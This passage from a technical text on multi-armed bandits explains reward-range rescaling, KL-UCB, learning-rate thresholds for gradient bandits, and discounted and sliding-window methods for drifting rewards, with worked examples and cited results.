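Hoeffding's inequality in the form above applies to rewards between 0 and 1. For any other range, the learner must first rescale the rewards, which requires their smallest and largest possible values. If it assumes a range of 0 to 10 when the rewards never leave 0 to 1, the bonus is ten times too large, and in the long run the learner plays each bad arm about a hundred times as often as it needs to. If it assumes too small a range, the guarantee no longer holds.

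It can't learn the range during play without incurring more regret. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020) proved in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* that when the range is unknown, no rule that does tolerably well on all problems can keep its regret logarithmic. The difficulty comes from not knowing the upper end of the range. Suppose B also gives a reward of 300 once in a thousand plays. Its mean rises to about 0.8, well above A's, but a learner that has played B 500 times has a 61% chance of never having seen the large reward. A rule can still achieve regret that grows only slightly faster than ln T, but its worst-case guarantee is then weaker. If a rule's worst-case regret grows like √T, the best possible rate, its regret on easy problems must grow at least that fast too.

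In a game, the range of an agent's payoffs depends on what the other agents might do. In Claus and Boutilier's game with payoffs from −30 to 11, rescaling to [0, 1] shrinks the difference between the two coordinated outcomes, 11 and 7, to 4/41, or about 0.1. The −30 penalty therefore makes UCB1 slow to separate the two outcomes, even if the agents never incur it again. An independent learner that sees only its own payoffs may not know the range.

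### KL-UCB

Hoeffding's inequality treats all means alike, but an average of 0/1 rewards is much more precise when the mean is close to 0 or 1. KL-UCB makes use of this. Its index is the largest value q for which

n · I(average, q) ≤ ln t

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound. (The proof adds 3 ln ln t on the right-hand side.) There is no closed formula for q, but a computer finds it in a few steps. In the decision after 200 rounds, KL-UCB gives A an index of 0.71 and B an index of 0.90. It also chooses B, but by a much smaller margin than UCB1, and its index can never exceed 1.

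Garivier and Cappé proved that KL-UCB attains the Lai–Robbins bound for 0/1 rewards. It does so because, when B's average reward equals its mean, B's index stays above A's mean exactly as long as n is below ln t / I(μ_B, μ_A), which is the number of plays the lower bound requires. In *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2013), Cappé, Garivier and colleagues extended the result to other families of rewards and showed that UCB is the special case that uses the divergence for normal distributions.

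The gain depends on the arms' means. When they are near 0.5, the two divergences almost coincide, so in the running example KL-UCB has hardly any advantage over UCB with the half-width bonus. For means of 0.9 and 0.8, the leading term in the number of plays of the worse arm falls from 50 ln T to 22.5 ln T. In simulations the advantage was smaller than that ratio suggests, but it was larger in a ten-armed test where the best arm gave a reward only 10% of the time, as is common in online advertising. KL-UCB did poorly in a third test, with rewards spread between 0 and 10, because it allowed for as much variability as if every reward were either 0 or 10. A version with a divergence suited to those rewards did far better, but choosing it again requires knowing something about the rewards.

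### Certain choices and equal weights

The history of play determines which arm a UCB rule picks, except when two indices tie for highest. Unlike with epsilon-greedy, the only other randomness in the learner's behaviour comes from the rewards. This is harmless in a fixed environment, which does not react to the learner's choices. But another agent that knows the rule and the learner's rewards can compute the next choice and exploit it. If two UCB learners in a symmetric game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma start alike and break ties alike, they make the same move in every round.

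UCB1 also gives every reward from an arm the same weight, however old it is, which is the right way to estimate a mean that doesn't change. The theorem from Auer and colleagues requires only that the expected value of an arm's next reward be the same whatever its earlier rewards were, so the rewards don't have to be independent. This condition fails when the rewards drift or an opponent is learning.

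Suppose the learner has played A 9,000 times with an average of 0.6 when A's mean drops to 0.4. It takes another 3,000 plays of A to bring the average down to 0.55, because UCB1 gives old rewards the same weight as new ones. Discounted and sliding-window versions of UCB avoid this by discounting or discarding old rewards. An improvement in B is just as hard for UCB1 to detect. By the formula of Han and colleagues, UCB1 plays B about 855 times between rounds 10,000 and 100,000 if the means do not change, or roughly once in 105 rounds, and each new reward is averaged with at least 877 old ones.

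## How gradient bandits explore, and what their learning rate hides

A gradient bandit stores only a preference for each arm, whereas UCB1 chooses arms from their average rewards and play counts. Every reward shifts the gradient bandit's preferences a little, and the learning rate η determines how far. This is the algorithm's only setting, and it has no exploration rate or bonus.

The method is a special case of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 for problems with many situations. Much of its appeal comes from these larger problems, because a neural network can output preferences directly, whereas confidence bounds are hard to compute outside simple settings, as Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*.

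### From preferences to probabilities

Write Hₐ for the preference of arm a. The softmax rule gives that arm the probability

pₐ = e^(Hₐ) / Σ_b e^(H_b)

All preferences start at zero, so the arms start out equally likely. In each round the learner does the following:

1. Draw an arm from the current probabilities, play it and observe the reward r.
2. Add η · r · (1 − p) to the preference of the arm just played, where p is the probability it had.
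3. Subtract η · r · pₐ from the preference of every other arm a.

If two arms have equal preferences and the learning rate is 0.4, a reward of 1 from arm A raises A's preference by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and lowers B's by 0.2. The difference is now 0.4, so A's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. A second reward of 1 from A has a smaller effect, raising A's probability to 0.67, because that probability is already higher.

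If the second reward comes from B instead, A's probability drops to 0.48. Each arm has then given one reward of 1, but the learner slightly favors B because its reward came last. The learner's state depends on the order of the rewards, so it cannot be computed from averages and counts alone.

In the running example, where every reward is 0 or 1, a reward of 0 changes nothing and a reward of 1 favors the arm just played, so A gains on B only because it yields a 1 more often. In the first round at η = 0.4, the difference between the preferences moves toward A by 0.02 on average, while any single reward of 1 moves it by 0.4 toward the arm just played. Much of what follows depends on this drift being small relative to the noise.

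### Why the update follows the gradient

The learner's expected reward in a round is V = Σ_b p_b μ_b. A small increase in Hₐ raises pₐ at the rate pₐ(1 − pₐ) and lowers every other p_b at the rate pₐ p_b. The gradient of V is therefore

∂V/∂Hₐ = pₐ(1 − pₐ)μₐ − Σ_{b≠a} pₐ p_b μ_b = pₐ(μₐ − V)

Compare this with the average change that the update makes to Hₐ. With probability pₐ the learner plays a and adds η(1 − pₐ)r. With probability p_b it plays another arm b and subtracts η pₐ r. The average is

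η [ pₐ(1 − pₐ)μₐ − Σ_{b≠a} p_b pₐ μ_b ] = η pₐ(μₐ − V)

which is η times the gradient. Each update is thus an unbiased estimate of the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. On average, an arm's preference rises if its mean is above V and falls if its mean is below V.

Many versions replace the reward r in steps 2 and 3 with r − B, where B is a baseline. The baseline may depend on past rewards but not on the arm played in the current round. It adds −ηB[pₐ(1 − pₐ) − (1 − pₐ)pₐ] = 0 to the average change in Hₐ, so the estimate stays unbiased, but it does change the individual steps. With B = 0.5, a reward of 1 in the first round raises the chosen arm's probability from 0.5 to 0.55 instead of 0.60, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.45.

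The usual baseline is the average of all past rewards. Mei and colleagues showed that a baseline helps by narrowing the range of values in the update, which reduces noise and permits a larger learning rate. But in their simulations, the average-reward baseline did worse than no baseline when the best of ten arms started with only a 2 or 3% chance of being chosen. The learner then spent most rounds on an inferior arm, and the baseline settled near that arm's mean. When the learner did choose the best arm, the reward was only slightly above the baseline, so it hardly raised the arm's preference.

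### Why exploration fades without a schedule

With two arms, the difference between the preferences, D = H_A − H_B, grows on average by 2ηΔ · p_A · p_B per round. Once the learner strongly prefers A, p_B is roughly e^(−D). Ignoring noise, p_B then falls by about 2ηΔ · p_B² per round, which gives

p_B ≈ 1 / (2ηΔt)

The learner's exploration thus falls in proportion to 1/t, as it does under the epsilon-greedy schedule of Auer and colleagues, but without anyone programming the decline. At η = 0.05 in the running example, p_B is about 100/t, or 1% at round 10,000. Under the epsilon-greedy schedule with c = 5 and d = 0.1, the learner still plays B 5% of the time then.

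The decline comes from the factors 1 − p and pₐ in the update. When A has a probability of 0.99, a reward from A adds only 0.01η to its preference. A reward from B would add 0.99η to B's preference, but the learner plays B only once in 100 rounds.

Gradient methods with random errors normally need a learning rate that shrinks over time, because otherwise the errors keep moving the solution. Mei and colleagues found that gradient bandits are an exception. They proved that the average squared size of the update is at most proportional to the probability that the learner plays an arm other than its current favorite, so the noise shrinks as the learner settles on one arm. They also proved that no arm's probability can fall faster than 1/t, which is slow enough for the learner to keep trying every arm forever.

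If p_B followed the formula exactly, the regret would be about ln T / (2η), and a larger learning rate would always be better. The formula leaves out the runs in which noise leads the learner to the wrong arm.

### Convergence at any constant rate

Mei and colleagues gave the first proof of logarithmic regret for a gradient bandit with a constant learning rate. For rewards between −1 and 1, they set η = Δ² / (40 K^(3/2)), where K is the number of arms and Δ is the smallest difference between any two arms' mean rewards. In the running example, η is about 0.00009. After 10,000 rounds, the probability of choosing A would have risen only from 0.50 to about 0.51, so the learner would have done hardly better than choosing at random.

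Their proof also has a gap, which Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* The proof treats the lowest probability the learner ever assigns to the best arm as independent of the learner's current loss, although the two are related. Baudry and colleagues repaired the argument for two arms but found no easy repair for more.

A year later, *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) dropped the restriction on η. If no two arms have the same mean, the probability of playing the best arm converges to 1 almost surely for *any* constant learning rate. For two arms, the main step is showing that the learner cannot end up playing only B. If it did, it would play A only finitely often, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the probabilities p_A would have a finite sum. Once the learner had stopped playing A, each round would change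 the preferences by at most η · p_A, so the total change would also be finite. But then p_A would stay above some positive constant and its sum would be infinite, a contradiction. The learner therefore plays both arms infinitely often, and in the long run the drift towards the better arm outweighs the noise.

Their simulations show that settling on the best arm can take more than a million rounds when the learning rate is high. They ran the learner ten times for a million rounds at each of four learning rates, using four arms with mean rewards from −0.4 to 0.2. At η = 1 and η = 10, all runs soon settled on the best arm. At η = 100, one run was still stuck on a worse arm at the end, and at η = 1,000, three were. The successful runs at these high rates came closer to the optimum than any run at η = 1.

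A learner can get stuck after a single reward. In the running example with η = 10, the first reward of 1 raises the probability of choosing the arm that gave it from 0.5 to 0.99995. That arm is B in 45% of runs, and the learner then tries A only about once every 22,000 rounds.

Convergence therefore doesn't imply low regret. Baudry and colleagues show this with an epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration rate is 1/(t ln t). These rates have an infinite sum, so the learner eventually finds the best arm. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of no exploration at all in T rounds is of order 1/ln T. This makes the regret at least of order T/ln T, which is almost linear.

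A gradient bandit has a similar problem when the best arm's probability becomes small. The drift towards that arm is proportional to this probability, so recovery slows as the probability shrinks. In the running example with η = 0.05, a learner whose p_A has dropped to 0.001 takes about 100,000 rounds to bring it back to one half, if we ignore noise. Recovery is just as slow if p_A is small because B was the better arm until the means changed.

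### A threshold for two arms

Baudry and colleagues worked out which learning rates keep regret low when there are two arms. Let p be the probability of the better arm. The expected loss in a round is Δ(1 − p), which they split using

1 − p = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²

Summing the first part over all rounds and multiplying by Δ gives what they call the post-convergence regret. This equals the expected final preference of the better arm divided by η, because that preference grows on average by ηΔp(1 − p) per round. They proved that this expected preference grows at most logarithmically in T, whatever the learning rate. The same calculation for the second part gives the failure regret, which is large only if the learner spends many rounds with p far from 1.

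To bound the failure regret, they followed the odds against the better arm, x = (1 − p)/p = e^(−D). Upward and downward steps of equal size in D do not cancel out in x. For example, multiplying the odds by e^(0.1) or by e^(−0.1) with equal probability raises them by 0.5% on average. Noise therefore pushes the average odds up by an amount proportional to η², while the drift pulls them down in proportion to ηΔ. For rewards between −1 and 1, the result is that x changes on average by at most

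−2η(1 − p)²(Δ − ηC)

per round, where C is slightly above 1 for small η and never exceeds e^(2η). If ηC < Δ, the average odds fall. They start at 1 and cannot become negative, so the expected sum of (1 − p)² over all rounds is at most 1/(2η(Δ − ηC)), however long the run. The complete bound is

R(T) ≤ ln(1 + 4ηΔT) / (2η) + Δ / (2η(Δ − ηC))

At η = 0.05 in the running example, the first term is 53 and the second is 21, for a total of about 74 over 10,000 rounds.

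| Rounds | Gradient bandit bound, η = 0.05 | Gradient bandit bound, η = 0.01 | UCB1, from the formula | Lai–Robbins formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74 | 241 | 88 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 97 | 355 | 173 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 120 | 470 | 249 | 68 |

When η is half the gap, the gradient bandit's regret bound is lower than the regret that Han and colleagues' formula gives for UCB1. But choosing that η requires knowing the gap, which UCB1 does not use. A cautious choice of η = 0.01 more than triples the gradient bandit's bound.

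A low learning rate also reduces reward on easy problems, because the gap hardly affects the first term of the bound. With a gap of 0.5 and η = 0.05, the bound at 10,000 rounds is still about 80, while the formula gives a regret of about 31 for UCB1. UCB1 drops a clearly inferior arm after a few plays, but a gradient bandit with a low learning rate is slow to drop any arm.

The limit on η depends on both the gap and the noise. Baudry and colleagues note that their proof allows larger learning rates if the squared rewards are small on average. In the running example, the average squared reward is at most 0.6, which raises the limit from just under 0.1 to about 0.15. Subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the rewards makes every squared value 0.25, and the limit is then about 0.3. In each case, halving the gap would roughly halve the limit.

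### What happens above the threshold

They also proved that the condition is necessary. Suppose arm A gives +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, and arm B always gives 0. The gap is again 0.1, but only plays of A change the preferences. If A's early rewards average −0.1 instead of +0.1, each play lowers D by about 2ηΔ on average. After about ln(2T) / (2ηΔ) such plays, the probability of choosing A falls to 1/(2T), and the learner then has a more than one-half chance of not playing A again within T rounds.

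The probability of so long a run of bad luck is about e^(−2Δ²n) for n plays, which here is of order T^(−Δ/η). The learner then loses nearly ΔT, so the expected regret is at least of the order

T^(1 − Δ/η)

apart from logarithmic factors. At η = 0.2, twice the gap, this is √T, and at η = 0.5 it is T^0.8. If η is smaller than the gap, the exponent is negative and the contribution of these runs vanishes as T grows. The threshold thus lies very close to η = Δ.

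Their simulations used a similar problem, in which B gave +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each learning rate they made 10,000 runs and counted how many had a higher regret than choosing at random throughout:

| Rounds | η = 0.05 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

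The decline in each column fits the theory well. If the share of failed runs is proportional to T^(−Δ/η), four times as many rounds should halve it at η = 0.2 and reduce it by a quarter at η = 0.5. It fell by 53% and 22%, respectively. The rate η = 0.1, at the threshold, also did well in practice, although neither theorem covers it.

In runs that succeed, regret is roughly proportional to 1/η, so it falls as the learning rate η rises. Someone who tunes the rate on a handful of test runs will therefore tend to choose one that is too high, just as they would tend to choose a UCB bonus that is too narrow.

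### Learning rates that do not use the gap

If the gap is unknown but the number of rounds is not, Baudry and colleagues recommend η = √(ln T / T) for two arms. If this rate is well below the gap, their theorem applies and regret is of order ln T / η = √(T ln T). If it isn't, the gap itself is at most of order √(ln T / T), and even always playing the worse arm costs no more than about √(T ln T). For a run of unknown length, they proved a similar guarantee for the rate

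ηₜ = √(ln t / t)

with ln t replaced by 1 in the first two rounds. This rate is about 0.21 at round 100, 0.03 at round 10,000 and 0.004 at round 1,000,000.

With the gap-free learning rate, the gradient bandit loses the logarithmic regret guarantee that UCB1 keeps. Its regret bound grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when the arms are easy to tell apart. The gap-free rate also decreases over time, and a constant learning rate had seemed to make such a schedule unnecessary.

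### More than two arms

Baudry and colleagues proved that the learning rate η must shrink at least as fast as 1/K, where K is the number of arms, for regret to stay logarithmic on all problems with a given minimum gap Δ. This is because the best arm's preference changes the same way whether it competes with one inferior arm or with a hundred identical ones that share the same total probability. The learner therefore commits equally fast in both cases, but with a hundred alternatives it has tried each one far less often. They conjectured that the critical rate is about 2Δ/K, which agrees with the threshold for two arms. In their simulations with ten arms and a minimum gap of 0.1, only the rates 0.01 and 0.02 produced logarithmic average regret, and about 30% of runs failed at a rate of 0.5.

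Over a long but finite run, even a learning rate of 2Δ/K can be far too high. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) examines a problem with two good arms whose means are close together and many arms that are much worse. At first the bad arms keep the expected reward V below the means of both good arms, so the preferences for both rise. Each preference rises in proportion to its arm's current probability, so whichever good arm gets ahead tends to pull further ahead.

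For example, suppose A and B have means of 0.6 and 0.5 and all other arms have a mean of 0. If A's probability is 0.15 and B's is 0.22, V is 0.2. The average change in A's preference is η × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.060η, and the change in B's is η × 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.066η, so B's lead grows although A is better. This cannot happen with only two arms, because V then lies between the two means and the worse arm's preference always falls on average. A baseline doesn't stop B's lead from growing, since it doesn't affect the average changes.

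While the bad arms lose probability, this feedback magnifies any early difference between A and B. The gap contributes a difference of order Δ in A's favor, and noise contributes one of order √η in either direction. If √η is well above Δ, the learner in effect picks between A and B at random. By the time the bad arms no longer matter, one of the two good arms has nearly all the probability. If that arm is B, the learner faces a two-armed problem from a very poor starting point, with almost no probability on A.

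The random choice has little influence only if η is at most of order Δ², which is 0.01 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01. Lattimore proved that regret on this problem is proportional to Δ · T when η is above this level and below a limit of order 1/K. The proof requires a number of arms that grows only with the logarithm of T/Δ. It applies to a continuous-time version of the algorithm, in which Brownian motion replaces the separate random rewards. Simulations of the ordinary algorithm showed the same behavior with a gap of 0.002, but not with only three arms.

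For the ordinary, discrete-time algorithm there is a proved upper bound. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, showed that if

η ≤ Δ_min² / (120 · Δ_max · ln(TK))

then regret is at most of order K · ln K · ln T / η, where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps. At the highest rate allowed, the bound grows like 1/Δ_min² as the best arms become closer, compared with 1/Δ_min for UCB1. The constant 120 makes the condition very strict. In the running example it requires η to be below about 0.00008, which again leaves the learner close to coin-tossing for 10,000 rounds. Lattimore calls the low rate "disappointing" but expects the dependence on Δ_min² to be unavoidable, unless the algorithm is for some reason better behaved in discrete time.

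Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved logarithmic regret for any number of arms at a constant learning rate of order Δ/K, the scale that Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. Their theorem holds in continuous and discrete time, and the discrete version allows a baseline. But the bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. With ten arms and gaps between 0.1 and 0.5, it is above a trillion. This result is compatible with Lattimore's because the number of arms in Lattimore's problem grows with the logarithm of T, so such a constant grows like a power of T. A rate of order Δ/K ensures that the learner eventually recovers from a wrong choice, but avoiding that choice requires a rate of order Δ².

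### SAMBA, and where the gap reappears

*Regret Analysis of a Markov Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-arm Bandits* (Denisov and Walton, 2020) instead applies the gradient steps to the probabilities themselves. Its algorithm, SAMBA, treats the arm with the highest probability as the leader and uses a learning rate α between 0 and 1. If the leader gives a reward r, every other arm's probability p falls by αp²r divided by the leader's probability. If another arm gives a reward r, its own probability p rises by αpr. In both cases, the leader receives the remaining probability.

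For rewards of 0 or 1 they proved that regret is logarithmic for any number of arms if

α < Δ / (μ⋆ − Δ)

In the running example this limit is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. It does not shrink with the number of arms, which is an advantage over the softmax version, but it depends on the gap. If α is above the limit, the proof suggests that the learner may settle on an arm whose mean is as low as about 1 − α times the best mean.

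They also proposed a version that makes no reference to the gap. It lowers each arm's learning rate as the arm's probability p falls:

α(p) = β / ln(e − ln p), with β between 0 and 1

However small the gap, α(p) eventually drops below the limit, and regret grows faster than ln T only by a factor of ln(e + ln T), which is about 2.5 at 10,000 rounds. The bound also contains a constant for the early rounds, before the best arm has established itself. The theorem does not limit this constant, which may be very large because α(p) falls extremely slowly. With β = 1, α(p) is 0.81 at a probability of 0.5 and still 0.40 at 0.0001. An arm's probability would have to fall to about 10^(−63) for the rate to get below the limit of 0.2 in the running example. With β = 0.2 the rate is below the limit from the start, but knowing to choose 0.2 requires knowing roughly how large the gap is.

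Gradient bandits thus replace the exploration rate with a learning rate whose safe value depends on the gap, as does the safe value of the parameter d in the epsilon-greedy schedule. A learning rate that is too high does no visible harm in most runs, because the learner settles quickly and usually on the right arm. The harm occurs in the few runs where it settles on the wrong arm, which is hard to detect from the learner's own rewards.

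## When rewards drift: forgetting old data

A learner that relies on plain averages is slow to notice a change once its record is long. In the running example, suppose a learner has played A 10,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, when A's mean falls to 0.3. B, with its mean of 0.5, is now the better arm. After n more plays, A's average is about

(6,000 + 0.3n) / (10,000 + n)

and it drops below 0.5 only when n passes 5,000. Each of those plays loses 0.2, for a total of 1,000. UCB1's bonuses bring B back somewhat earlier. If we apply the formula of Han and colleagues to the falling average, UCB1 plays B in every second round by about 2,700 rounds after the change.

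The simplest remedy is to move the average by a constant fraction of the difference between the new reward and the old average:

average ← average + 0.1 × (reward − average)

The weight of an old reward now shrinks by 10% with every new one. Once A's mean has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3, its expected average after n more plays is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ, which is below 0.5 after four plays. But even while A's mean is still 0.6, noise gives this average a standard deviation of about 0.11, so it falls below 0.5 in roughly one round out of five. A step of 0.01 reduces that to about one round in 500, but the expected average then takes 41 plays to fall below 0.5 after the drop.

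A gradient bandit has no averages to correct, but its preferences also carry the past. Let p be A's probability and D the difference between the two preferences. Once A has fallen to 0.3, the means differ by Δ = 0.2 in B's favor, and D shrinks on average by 2ηp(1 − p)Δ per round. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.999, that is 0.00004 per round, and D must come down from ln 999, or 6.9, to zero. The decline speeds up as p falls. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) = e^D + 2 + e^(−D), adding up the time spent at each value of D gives

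rounds to even odds = (e^D − e^(−D) + 2D) / (2ηΔ) = 1,013 / 0.04 ≈ 25,000

Lowering p from 0.999 to 0.99 takes about 22,600 of these rounds. The calculation ignores noise, and individual runs will vary widely because at first the learner plays B only once in 1,000 rounds.

With the original gap of 0.1, the same formula shows that the learner took about 50,000 rounds to reach 0.999. Unlearning takes half as long as learning did, whatever the learning rate. The ratio is also one half for the plain average (5,000 plays against 10,000), so relative to the time spent learning, a gradient bandit forgets no faster than a plain average, which never discards old data.

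### An improvement that nobody sees

When A gets worse, a learner playing A sees it in its own rewards. If A stays at 0.6 and B improves from 0.5 to 0.8, that learner's rewards don't change. A constant step doesn't help by itself, because the learner's average for B stays the same until it plays B. With ε fixed at 0.1 and a step of 0.1, B's average needs four plays to pass A's, which take about 80 rounds. A greedy learner never discovers the improvement. The gradient bandit with p = 0.999 again needs about 25,000 rounds, since its drift depends only on the difference between the means.

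UCB1 can respond faster when an arm improves than when it declines. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) simulated three arms over 10,000 rounds. Two had constant means of 0.5 and 0.3, while the third rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. UCB1 switched to the third arm very quickly because it had played that arm so rarely that the arm's confidence interval was still wide. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the first arm.

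### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, lets both the rewards and the play counts fade. Its memory depends on a discount factor γ slightly below 1. After playing each arm once, the learner repeats these steps:

1. Multiply every arm's play count and reward total by γ.
2. Add 1 to the count of the arm just played, and add its reward to that arm's total.
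3. Divide each arm's total by its count N to get its discounted average.
4. Play the arm with the highest value of average + 2√(ξ ln n / N), where n is the sum of all the counts and ξ is a constant above 1/2.

With γ = 0.999 the counts never add up to more than 1,000, so the learner in effect uses only about the last 1,000 rounds. A's average falls below 0.5 after about 405 plays instead of 5,000. Fading the counts also lets the learner discover improvements in arms it has stopped playing. While an arm goes unplayed, its N shrinks, so its bonus doubles about every 1,400 rounds, far faster than under UCB1.

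Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, drops old data abruptly. It computes each arm's average and count N from only the last τ rounds and adds a bonus of √(ξ ln τ / N), with ln t replacing ln τ before round τ. If an arm has no plays left in the window, the learner plays it again. With τ = 1,000, A's average falls below 0.5 once a third of its plays in the window came after the change.

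Both rules keep exploring at a steady rate even if the rewards never change. With τ = 1,000 and ξ = 1/2, the two indices in the running example balance at about 130 plays of B per 1,000 rounds. Those plays lose 13 units of reward per 1,000 rounds, compared with 5 for epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and S abrupt changes, Garivier and Moulines proved that sliding-window UCB plays an arm while it is inferior at most about

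C · T ln τ / τ + S · τ

times, where C is roughly 4ξ/Δ² plus a smaller term and Δ is the arm's smallest gap during its inferior periods. The first part is the cost of learning the arms afresh in each of T/τ windows. The second allows for τ rounds of misleading data after each change. A longer window reduces one and increases the other, and τ = 2√(T ln T / S) balances them, with regret of order √(S · T ln T). Discounted UCB with γ = 1 − ¼√(S/T) comes within a further factor of √(ln T).

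For 100,000 rounds and four changes, these formulas give a window of 1,073 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9984. Both formulas require knowing T and S in advance. With a gap of 0.1, the bound at that window exceeds 100,000 plays, the length of the whole run, so it gives no useful limit. The simulations are better evidence for runs of this length. After round 5,000 of the three-armed test, both rules returned to the first arm far sooner than UCB1 did. In a second test, they tracked an arm whose mean rose and fell smoothly in cycles.

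Discounting also helps learners that don't use confidence bounds. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) used bandits to choose settings for NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between graphics processors. When the best setting changed during a run, a softmax learner using plain averages lost 5.45% relative to an oracle that always used the current best setting. Discounted averages cut the loss to 0.93%.

### Why logarithmic regret is dangerous here

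Garivier and Moulines proved that no single rule can keep UCB1's logarithmic regret when the means are fixed and still cope with changes. If a policy has regret R in a fixed environment, its regret is at least of order T/R in some version of that environment with two changes. (The theorem excludes policies that play the inferior arm almost never or almost always.) For a policy with logarithmic regret, this lower bound is of order T / ln T, which is nearly linear.

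The argument starts from the fixed environment, where such a policy plays an inferior arm B only about ln T times. If we divide the run into roughly ln T blocks of equal length, there is at least one block in which the policy plays B no more than a few times on average. Now suppose B becomes the best arm during that block only. A few rewards from B are too little evidence to tell the two environments apart, so the learner goes on as before and misses most of the block, which lasts about T / ln T rounds. In the running example, a learner that just meets the Lai–Robbins bound plays B about 113 times between rounds 10,000 and 100,000, or about once every 800 rounds. B could be the better arm for several hundred rounds without the learner ever playing it.

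The two regrets multiply to at least a constant times T, so they can't both be below the order of √T. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, found the exact form of the trade-off for a simple family of problems without noise. One arm always yields 0.5. Every other arm yields less, but one of them may improve at an unknown time, and a single play is enough to recognize the improvement. Up to a constant factor, the best policy is to try another arm with a fixed small probability in every round until one of them turns out to have improved. For two arms, 100,000 rounds and an improvement from 0.4 to 0.6, the costs are:

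| Probability of a trial | Loss if nothing changes | Average wait after the improvement | Loss during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 rounds | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 rounds | 100 |
| 0.0032 | 32 | 316 rounds | 32 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 rounds | 10 |

Since the rewards have no noise, the learner has nothing to estimate, and all of its lost reward comes from checking whether the arms have changed. UCB rules are good at measuring the arms more precisely, but that would not reduce this loss.

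Settling for a good-enough arm doesn't remove the problem either. Satisficing regret counts only the shortfall below a target that some arm can meet, and in a fixed environment it can stay below a constant however long the run. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that a single change in the arms' mean rewards makes this impossible in general. With L ≥ 2 stretches of constant means, the best achievable regret grows at the rate L ln T, where T is the number of rounds.

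### Two measures of change

The number of switches S counts the rounds in which any mean changes. The variation budget V limits the total size of the changes:

Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V

If A falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in one step, S = 1 and the total variation is 0.3. If it falls by the same amount over 10,000 equal steps, the total variation is still 0.3 but S is 10,000. Counting switches therefore suits rare, abrupt changes, and the variation budget suits gradual drift.

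Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms, the best achievable dynamic regret is of order √((S + 1)T) in terms of switches and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T in terms of variation. Over 100,000 rounds, the first formula gives about 450 for the sudden fall and 32,000 for the slide, while the leading term of the second gives about 1,440 for both. *Combinatorial Semi-Bandit in the Non-Stationary Environment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that regret must grow linearly if the means can change without limit in every round, because the past then contains no information about the present.

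The exponents come from the choice of window. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) shows that with a window of w rounds, outdated rewards add at most about wV to the regret over the whole run, and noise adds about T/√w. Setting the two equal gives w = (T/V)^(2/3) and total regret of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). No algorithm can improve on this rate, because the best arm can change every w rounds while leading the others by only about 1/√w, a gap too small to detect reliably before the next change.

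Much of this regret is due to noise. For noiseless rewards and K arms, Zhang proved that the part of the regret due to drift is of order √(KT) times the smaller of V and √V. With two arms, 100,000 rounds and V = 0.3, this part is about 130, compared with more than 1,100 for the noisiest rewards, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

### Methods that do not need to know the amount of change

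A user rarely knows S or V beforehand, but an algorithm can learn the window length instead. *Hedging the Drift* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) divides the run into blocks and uses a second bandit algorithm to choose a window length for each block, with the reward earned in that block as feedback. The second algorithm also has to explore, which adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret. Over 100,000 rounds, that term is about 5,600, well above the 1,440 for a learner that knows V.

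Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, removed the extra term with an algorithm called MASTER. It schedules copies of a base algorithm, such as UCB1, at random over stretches of different lengths, and in each round follows the copy with the shortest current stretch. Copies with short stretches detect large changes quickly, while those with long stretches can detect small ones. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns much more than the current optimistic estimates allow, or if recent rewards fall far short of them. It doesn't need to be given S or V, and its regret matches the better of the two optimal rates up to logarithmic factors.

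These logarithmic factors are enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, noted that rewards between 0 and 1 limit how far an average can differ from an estimate, and that MASTER's thresholds exceed this limit in any run of realistic length. With two arms, a run must last at least 143 billion rounds before either test can trigger, so in practice MASTER restarts only at random times. The regret bound is larger than T, and therefore uninformative, up to about 400 trillion rounds.

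Testing the rewards directly for a change works better. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) describes the method for ordinary arms:

1. At regular intervals, play every arm once, whatever its record.
2. In all other rounds, follow a standard algorithm such as UCB1.
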